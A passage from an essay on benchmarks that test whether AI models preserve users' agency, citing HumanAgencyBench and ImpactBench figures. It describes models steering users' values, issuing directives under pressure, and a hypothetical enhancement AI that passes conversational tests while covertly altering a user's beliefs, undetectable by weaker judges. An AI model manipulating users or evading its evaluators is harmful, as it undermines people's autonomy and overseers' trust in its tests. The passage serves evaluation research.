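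The scores depend on contestable ideas of what supports agency. In the tests of value manipulation, the user has an odd priority, such as caring about palindromes more than money, and the model loses points for steering them back towards money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to keep politics and safety rules out of the test. But a good friend might well mention the lost salary, and a model that does so wouldn't necessarily tamper with Ana's faith. When 468 people judged a sample of replies, they agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to train models to maximise these scores.

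A newer test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), covered ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. In 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, another AI played the user and tried to draw the model into a failure. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesired behaviour in 43.9 per cent. On learning, the figures were 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed a sample, and their majority view matched the automated judge's in 83.3 per cent of cases.

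ImpactBench includes criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench. On these criteria, the models scored 72.7 per cent for desired behaviour and 45.8 per cent for avoiding undesired behaviour. We can't use these scores to judge whether models have improved since 2025, because the two benchmarks use different scoring and conversations.

Testing only an AI's first reply can miss failures that appear later in a conversation. When a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help in deciding whether to move for a better job, it began with questions and a way to compare the options. After the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer", and later wrote that it had been too certain. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count the instruction as a failure, which seems right given how little information the model had. But a person who has heard the considerations can ask for a recommendation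 and still make the decision themselves.

The models also offered teenagers small steps to try for themselves 26.7 percentage points less often than they offered them to adults, although young people have the most to lose by not learning to do things on their own.

### What the tests miss when an AI can alter minds directly

Both benchmarks score what a model writes to simulated users, so they can't measure how it changes a person's mind. Akbulut and colleagues came closer by asking real participants, after they had talked to an AI, whether they would sign a petition or donate money. Even this method works only because the conversation leaves participants' basic ability to judge it intact.

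An enhancement AI could pass every test of how it converses and still harm Ana. It could ask clarifying questions, correct her mistakes, leave the decision to her and encourage her to talk to her priest. If the fourth stage then dulled her response to prayer, testers would not find it in the transcript, and asking her afterwards would not reliably reveal it. They would need the same checks as for drift: a record from before the stage and reviewers outside the process.

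Averages are also a poor guide to rare and permanent harm. Suppose an AI respects a refusal in all 500 of a benchmark's tests. If those tests are a fair sample of real cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, it would alter 6,000 of every million people who refused. Unlike a chatbot's bad job advice, a permanent stage of enhancement could not be corrected in a later message.

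Another weakness of these benchmarks is that the judge, the model that scores the replies, is roughly as capable as the models it scores. An AI that understood persuasion and the brain far better than its judge could influence Ana in ways the judge would not recognise. Developers could still test a model by telling it that a fictional enhancement would greatly benefit a user, having the user refuse, and checking whether the model keeps pressing. A model that does so is unfit to offer enhancement, but passing the test shows only that a model accepts a refusal when conversation is its only means of influence.
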